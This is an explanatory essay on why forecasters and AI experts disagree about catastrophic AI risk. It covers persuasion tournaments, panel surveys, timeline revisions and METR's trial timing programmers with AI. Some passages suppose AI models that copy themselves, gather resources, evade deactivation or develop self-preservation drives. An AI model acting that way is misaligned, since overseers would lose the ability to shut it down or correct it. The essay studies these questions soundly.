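A positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would react much more strongly. The question reduces their disagreement on average only because a positive finding probably won't happen. Blake gave it a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Using that figure, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

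This is mostly arithmetic, not stubbornness. Whatever the question, each person's expected future estimate equals their present one, which is 22.9% for Yael and 0.2% for Blake. If they agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap would equal the present gap (as long as no answer would leave Blake more worried than Yael). The gap shrinks only because Yael thinks the finding is about 9 percentage points more likely than the compromise figure. Yael's estimate differs by 11 points depending on the finding, so the gap shrinks by about one point (9% of 11).

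Resolving a crux can close most of the gap between two people's risk estimates only if they disagree about how likely an event is but agree about what it would imply for the risk. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, entirely because the first thinks explosive economic growth by 2030 has a 1% chance and the second thinks it has a 44% chance. If both would move their risk estimates to 90% after such growth and to nearly zero without it, waiting until 2030 would settle their dispute.

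The real participants often disagreed about what events would mean. Ten said they would be more worried about catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, eight said they would be less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

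A sceptic who starts at 0.1% also can't expect to move far. They can't coherently assign more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The 5% figure has other limits. It covers one question at a time, and the researchers didn't ask about several surprising events happening together. The answers behind such figures were also unstable. The concerned participants estimated how likely they would consider a catastrophe after two deadly or costly AI disasters, the second larger than the first. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. People may also not know what will change their minds. The concerned group mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet political attention to AI led three of them to lower theirs within two months.

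### Demonstrations and theories

If testers found that models could copy themselves, gather resources and evade deactivation, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase in the odds. A theoretical solution for controlling AI's goals, accepted by most people who had thought about it carefully, would take the median concerned participant from 25% to 2% and leave the median sceptic unchanged.

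The sceptics distrusted forecasts based on thought experiments because reality, they said, rarely follows theories. They thought people could come up with a plausible story about AI killing everyone whether or not AI was dangerous, so the story was weak evidence, with a Bayesian likelihood ratio close to 1. A working demonstration would be harder to produce if the danger weren't real. The concerned participants answered that AI may change the world so much that the historical record is a poor guide, so forecasts have to rely more on theory.

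The sceptics trusted demonstrations but didn't expect one to persuade them soon. The median sceptic gave this one a 1% chance of happening by 2030. If we treat the group's medians as one person's beliefs, that person gives the demonstration only about a 10% chance by 2030 even if AI later causes a catastrophe, so another few years without it would barely reassure them.

### One crux appears to have resolved

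Most of the questions run until 2030, but one appears to have resolved early. That question was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, and an AI-assisted proof of it came in November 2026. Formally, a panel still has to agree that the AI supplied the key pieces.

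The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the sceptics were closer. One result is weak evidence of which group forecasts AI better, and neither group expected it to change their views much. The median concerned participant said it would leave their estimate of the risk at 20%, and the median sceptic said 0.12%.

The METR question is open until the end of 2030, and people may dispute its answer. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong was unsure how to interpret several definitions, and thought one reading of the test was much harder than the rest because humans would need a team of engineers to attempt it. A model could then pass or fail depending on which reading the judges chose.

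### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The two groups also gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives very bad within the next thousand years.

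| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up exactly.)

This question covers a longer period than the original one and includes milder disasters. Including milder disasters while still stopping at 2100 reduces the ratio between the groups' forecasts from well over a hundred to about five, but the gap in percentage points stays large. The forecasts come within ten points of each other only when the period is also extended. Nobody has shown that they can forecast even as far as 2100, so this agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right.

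The debate does help show where the two groups disagreed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would need humans for a long time, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that people might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

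The dispute may not matter for some decisions. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. By the cost rule described earlier, this is right for any fully effective precaution that costs less than a hundredth of the loss.

### Rival explanations of the stalemate

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the remaining disagreement is a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Each side then required the other to explain a long chain of events. Suppose a chain has five steps, each with an independent 50% chance. The chance of extinction is 3% if all five must go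 wrong for humanity to die out, but 97% if all five must go right for humanity to survive, and the calculation doesn't show which chain describes the world.

A less charitable explanation is motivated reasoning, where people believe what suits them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the concerned participants have more at stake, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by moving to 2% or 3%. But every concerned participant who changed their estimate became less worried, which would not be expected if this motive were driving them. Sceptics may also have motives, such as not wanting to look gullible.

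Some evidence suggests group loyalty on both sides. Among the questions ending in 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved theirs, while the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably weren't simply deferring to their peers. If people whose judgement a participant trusts have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince the participant too.

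The stalemate could also come from different priors. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with identical priors can't disagree if their rationality and current credences are common knowledge among them. After eight weeks, these participants knew one another's estimates well. So either they had different priors, or some of them weren't fully rational, or they doubted one another's rationality. The paper notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and the theorem doesn't show whose prior is better.

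Different priors would explain why so much discussion achieved so little. To go from 0.1% to 25%, a sceptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 333. Four independent reports like those in the earlier regulator example, each with a ratio of 4, would give a combined ratio of only 256. The debate mainly supplied arguments that many participants had already heard.

The same commenter who suspected bias also defended the sceptics' distrust of long arguments, saying that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one which fails to persuade people chosen for their record of good predictions probably isn't good enough. Another commenter thought that the concerned have to use such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. The superforecasters' record also gives the first commenter's argument less support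 than it seems to, because it comes mainly from questions about world events within two years, and nobody knows how well it carries over to predictions about 2100.

All three explanations predict that people will hardly change their minds, so we can't tell from the stalemate which is right. A third commenter suggested checking whether people concerned about AI risk also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they do, they have a general habit of thought, and researchers could test how well it works on questions with known answers. If they trust such arguments only about AI, bias becomes more likely.

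### Scholars who worked with their opponents

Disagreements about AI may not be unusually stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave an answer the researchers classed as complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough.

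Those scholars had an advantage over the AI debaters because they could run experiments together. They often found that each theory held under different conditions, so both sides could keep part of their view. The AI debaters can't compromise that way on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, because the question has a yes-or-no answer.

The survey probably makes such projects look better than they are. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who took part came from a project that had finished or nearly finished. The survey also relied on scholars' memories of their own beliefs, whereas the AI project recorded estimates before and after. Of the 22 AI debaters, 15 changed their estimates for reasons other than a typing error, while a third of the scholars reported a change. But one of those 15 only moved from 0.1% to 0.12%, and might well have told a survey that nothing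 had changed.

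## Forecasters who underestimated AI progress and how they revised their views

It is too early to check most of the forecasts that the debaters made in 2023. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger project, also covered events only two or three years away, so we now know how some of its forecasts turned out. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes, along with near-term progress in several technologies. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more.

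### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages, which one of the organisers explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers combined the teams, and the two groups had to deal with each other's arguments. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

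The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasion. In their recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting Persuasion Tournament*, they asked for explanations that would change other people's views in the right direction. The right direction becomes clear fairly soon for a forecast about 2024, but not for one about extinction by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already pointed out that feedback on forecasts of existential risk is slow and that good substitutes for it are hard to find.

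For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions were closest scored highest. This method rewards people for knowing others' opinions, which may or may not go with knowing the risk. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the best predictors were less worried. The AI experts in the top fifth gave a median chance of 0.24% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people, and superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at predicting one another, as a small group who often discuss forecasts. The top scorers' low estimates are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

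### Why few people changed their minds

At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert's forecast was 3%, still about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they can't soon be proven wrong. They base this on finding that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how much long-term risk other people would forecast. But the first finding could also arise because these believers think AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than people, which would lead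 them to make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and extreme ones for the century.

Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting over a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The eight-week debate in 2023 offered regular video calls and still produced little convergence, so better conversations probably wouldn't have been enough.

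The question's format may also have affected the size of the gap. In a separate public survey, people who answered in odds (such as 1 in 10,000) put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible. But even a far smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between those two groups.

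Answers to the near-term questions could have shown whether arguing with opponents made people more accurate. But Karger told 80,000 Hours that too few participants had answered them early in the tournament to compare their first and last forecasts, which he called a flaw in the project. So we know how accurate the final forecasts were, but not whether the debate had improved them.

### Four AI results that most forecasters thought unlikely

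By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three were scores on standard tests for language models. The fourth, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, was a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

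| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone is weak evidence that the superforecasters' method was bad. Even with a good method, about two in a hundred unrelated events given a 2.3% chance should happen.

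Four surprises in the same direction are harder to dismiss than one. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they weren't independent, because faster progress in language models made all of them more likely. If they had been so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the others, the chance would have been 2.3% by the superforecasters' probabilities and 8.6% by the experts'. The right figures lie between these extremes. They still suggest that both groups expected AI to improve too slowly and that the experts were closer, but treating the results as independent exaggerates the evidence.

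The four questions are also a selection from 38, and on some of the others the forecasters were too optimistic about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. A forecaster who concluded from the AI results that all technology moves faster than expected would have made these climate forecasts less accurate.

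Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it didn't beat the trend rule either.

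### Whom to trust about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risk. It found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of each risk by 2100.

One reason is that the test could hardly have separated the two sides. The participants who were most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed on the near-term questions, so their scores would have been similar whatever happened. Thirty-eight questions also measure skill only roughly, which makes a real correlation harder to detect. Forecasting skill may still help people judge extinction risk, but nobody can yet use these scores to choose between a worried forecaster and an unworried one.

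Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but they did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction as well. A survey after the tournament provides some evidence on this. Participants estimated extinction risk by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar compares these answers with the same people's tournament forecasts of extinction from AI.

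| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters would more than quadruple their risk estimate if they became certain of AGI by 2070, so their views on AI progress affect their views on risk. But their estimate would still be lower than the one experts gave without that assumption. The experts would raise their estimate too, so the gap between the two groups would grow from under 2 percentage points to 5. Most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, and the test scores and the Olympiad provide little evidence about that.

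For a question about the next few years, a sensible reader would start from the current trend and the median forecast of a varied group, and give AI experts some extra weight on AI progress. For extinction, the accuracy check is no reason to prefer the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'. The experts also weren't a neutral sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about existential risk.

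### The same panel, nine months apart

The 2022 tournament recorded views at a single point in time. To track how views change, the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

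Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts the most and ended almost exactly where the experts had been nine months earlier. One would expect this if they had been slower to recognise AI progress and were catching up, but nobody can yet tell whether their new forecasts are more accurate, because AI's impact in 2040 is still unknown.

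Individual answers changed less consistently than the averages. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. That is about 40 people moving up and 29 moving down. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance nearly a quarter of the time. The averages are better evidence of a shift because they also include the many smaller moves. Much of the individual movement may have happened because people had forgotten their earlier answers and didn't reproduce them.

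Respondents to the 2026 survey also forecast when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. Among those who assumed it would come before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In 2022, experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060, though the definitions and the forecasters were different.

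People may simply tend to place AGI about two decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median date was 2061 in a survey of AI researchers published in 2018 and 2047 in a 2023 survey. The review leaves open whether the date changed in response to evidence or because of the old habit of putting AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The habit alone would push the date later as the years pass, so it doesn't explain why the date moved 14 years earlier. But 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, and the panel's 2050 was 24 years away in 2026, which looks like the habit. Asking the same people repeatedly should help researchers distinguish those who change their dates in response to events from those who only push them back as time passes.

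One of the panel's forecasts looked too low almost immediately. Panellists predicted the length of the longest software task an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed and with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

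### The revisions of November 2026

Some forecasters changed their dates much more. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. The group later pushed its dates back. In December 2025 its updated model put superintelligence in 2034, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave his own forecast as around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. Two months later the group judged that progress was at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, as Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports. In August 2026 the group said its dates had become only slightly earlier.

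*Q3.5 Timelines Update: Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, published on 10 November, reported that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and greatly slowed development. Previously, even the author who expected such AI soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

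The main reason was a report on the AI company Anthropic that METR had released five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If AI speeds up the work that produces better AI, progress can keep accelerating, so this finding affects forecasts more than another high test score would.

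The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was surprised that so many people found the report surprising, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he argues that many of the revisions should have come months before. He is right that, under Bayes' rule, people shouldn't revise their views much on news they already expected. But a company may have reasons to exaggerate its progress, so it was sensible to revise further once outsiders had examined the evidence and found more acceleration than they had expected. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so readers still have to take much of this on trust.

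Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date and then moved it back. The two changes can't both have brought him closer to the truth, but both may have been reasonable responses to the evidence at the time, since forecasters who respond well to news should sometimes reverse direction.

Others also brought their dates forward that month. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is partly separate evidence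 from METR's, but many of the month's revisions were responses to the METR report and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, looked at the same events and expected a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave between 35% and 65% for AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The outcome will be only limited evidence about whose forecasts are better. If one person gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 50%, the result favours the second by only 2.5 to 1 if the event happens, and the first by 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't.

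### Earlier dates and higher risk

The revisions by Sentinel and Patel, and Erdil's forecast, were about when AI will reach certain abilities, not how likely it is to cause a disaster. Someone can expect those abilities sooner without changing their estimate of the risk, or even lower that estimate if safety research has also gone better than expected.

In the panel's June 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave one estimate for a world in which AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

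| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose a person accepts the figures for 2100 and considers only these two worlds. If she thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, her overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 3.6%. If the news from Anthropic leads her to triple the chance of rapid progress to 60%, her estimate of catastrophe should nearly double, to 6.8%. A person who thought both worlds equally dangerous over the century wouldn't change her estimate.

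These figures don't show that experts have become more worried. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100, without assuming rapid progress, but that was a different group. Superforecasters do take some dangers from AI seriously. In the June survey, they gave a median 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The Institute planned to ask about AI's benefits in the next survey.

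Some of the public statements in November were about danger as well as dates. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, as seeing a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine adds that most people who worry about such risks still think they are more likely to be years away than months. For such a disaster to happen, AI would have to progress quickly, and the systems would also have to be able and inclined to do such harm, or people would have to use them for it. METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving is evidence about the speed of progress but provides little evidence about the other conditions.

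## AI researchers given safety readings and programmers who misjudged their own speed

People who work with AI every day can still misjudge it. Two 2025 studies looked for such errors. In one, AI experts answered questions about catastrophic risk and read short texts. In the other, researchers timed experienced programmers and compared the times with the programmers' beliefs about their own speed. Only the second study had a correct answer to check people's beliefs against.

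### What AI experts knew about safety research

Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people who worked in AI or had published on it, and 111 of them took part in the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

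The experts rated how well they knew several ideas from safety research and from ordinary machine learning.

| Idea | Rough meaning | Had at most heard of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different final goals tend to share sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
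| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Training a model to make the smallest average error on its examples | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many variables depend on one another | 41% |

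The survey's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Field concludes that people skilled at building AI don't necessarily know much about AI safety. But about four in ten experts also knew little or nothing about two established ideas in machine learning, so some of the gap may only reflect how specialised researchers are. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is much of what the term means.

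### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

The experts also rated their agreement with nine statements. Those who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who expected AI systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field describes these as two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

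The experts didn't divide neatly into two camps, however. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

Experts who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought that we can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the others, though the 15% is only three or four people. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers.

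Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If that is right, teaching sceptics the concepts should make them more concerned. But the survey measured familiarity and concern at the same time, so the concern may have come first. Someone who already worries about AI has a reason to read about it, and may take a job in AI safety and learn the terms there.

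A few safety researchers could produce the whole link between knowing a term and being concerned about AI risk. Suppose a survey reaches 10 safety researchers, who all know the term and all reject the claim that the risks are overstated. It also reaches 100 other experts, of whom 20 know the term. Among these 100, half of those who know the term call the risks overstated, and so do half of those who don't. In the full survey, 33% of the people who know the term call the risks overstated (10 of 30), compared with 50% of those who don't (40 of 80).

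The eight-week debate in 2023 also gives some reason to doubt that unfamiliarity is the main cause, since the sceptics' median estimate barely moved after they studied the case for concern. But they were mostly superforecasters, and AI researchers might respond differently. To find out, someone would have to teach the concepts to a randomly chosen half of a group of experts who didn't know them.

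### The readings

Field did run an experiment, but with readings instead of lessons on the concepts. Each expert read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, about the difficulty of giving AI the right goals
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns mainly about other technologies
- a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
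- a *WIRED* article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which served as the control because it didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

Afterwards, the experts rated the nine statements again. They agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Responses to the *WIRED* article were similar to responses to the other readings. The experts rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing, but those who found it convincing didn't necessarily change their views.

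Field takes the small shifts as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, and suggests that people may be defensive or find it hard to update. The experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text. If the changes in people's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, the margin of error for comparing two texts would be about half a point. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk moved ratings by 0.28 points in one experiment, and Field could easily have missed an effect of that size.

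Some of the experts also had specific objections to what they read. One complained that the text extrapolated naively from a set of data points, and another saw drama in it but no evidence. These may be good reasons not to change one's mind.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

It is easier to check whether an AI tool makes someone faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers between February and June 2025. They worked on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects typically had over a million lines of code.

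The trial had five steps:

1. The programmers listed real tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs. The tasks took about two hours on average.
2. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the programmer could use AI on that task. In total, the programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.
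4. The programmers did the work, usually recorded their screens, and reported the time they had spent. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.
5. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

| | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
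| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

Experts from outside the trial were even further off. The researchers described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and paid them more for better predictions. The economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38% less.

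### Why experience hadn't corrected the error

A programmer does each task only once. If she fixes a bug with AI in 70 minutes, she never sees how long it would have taken her without AI, so she has to guess. If she guesses 90 minutes, she will conclude that AI saved her 20, and she will see nothing in her daily work that shows otherwise.

A programmer could compare how long her tasks take with and without AI, but outside a trial she chooses when to use it. If she uses it mainly for easy jobs, those jobs will be quick whether or not AI helps. In the trial, a coin flip decides when she can use AI, so the two sets of tasks are similar on average apart from the use of AI.

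Chance can still make one set a little harder, and it did here. The tasks with AI took 34% longer in a simple comparison of averages, but the programmers had also forecast, before the coin flip, that those tasks would be somewhat longer. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 if not. The number b captures the difference AI makes between tasks with the same forecast, and the percentage change in time is e^b − 1. A value of b of about 0.17 gives the 19% slowdown.

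The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6). They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to help most. But they misjudged its overall effect on their speed, which they could not observe without a comparison.

In the recordings, programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. TIME quotes another explanation from Quentin Anthony, one of the 16 programmers, who compared AI to a "dopamine shortcut button" that programmers keep pressing because it might solve the whole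 problem at once.

### How strong the evidence is

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. The evidence that the programmers were wrong is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even if AI had made no difference, they would have been far off in believing that it saved 20% of their time.

The programmers were paid $150 an hour both with and without AI, so any incentive to work slowly applied in both cases. They reported their own times, but on the tasks with recordings, the length of the recordings gave almost the same slowdown (25%, compared with 24% from the reported times).

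Another objection is that the programmers hadn't learned to use the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points to one programmer, Anthony, who had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor and did speed up. After the study came out, a second programmer reported having over 100 hours of experience to the researchers. AI had slowed that programmer down, and including their tasks reduced the average speed-up among very experienced users to about zero. Data from two people isn't enough to show whether experience helps.

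Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. These programmers knew their code extremely well, which left AI less to contribute, and AI may help much more on small new projects or unfamiliar code. METR (2025) also worried that people would conclude that AI tools are not capable or useful in general. A programmer who stops believing that AI speeds her up by 20% and decides that it slows all programmers down probably still holds a false belief.

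### Why the slowdown is out of date

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers returned, 47 new ones joined, and together they did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results:

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Returning programmers, second experiment | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
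| New programmers, second experiment | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

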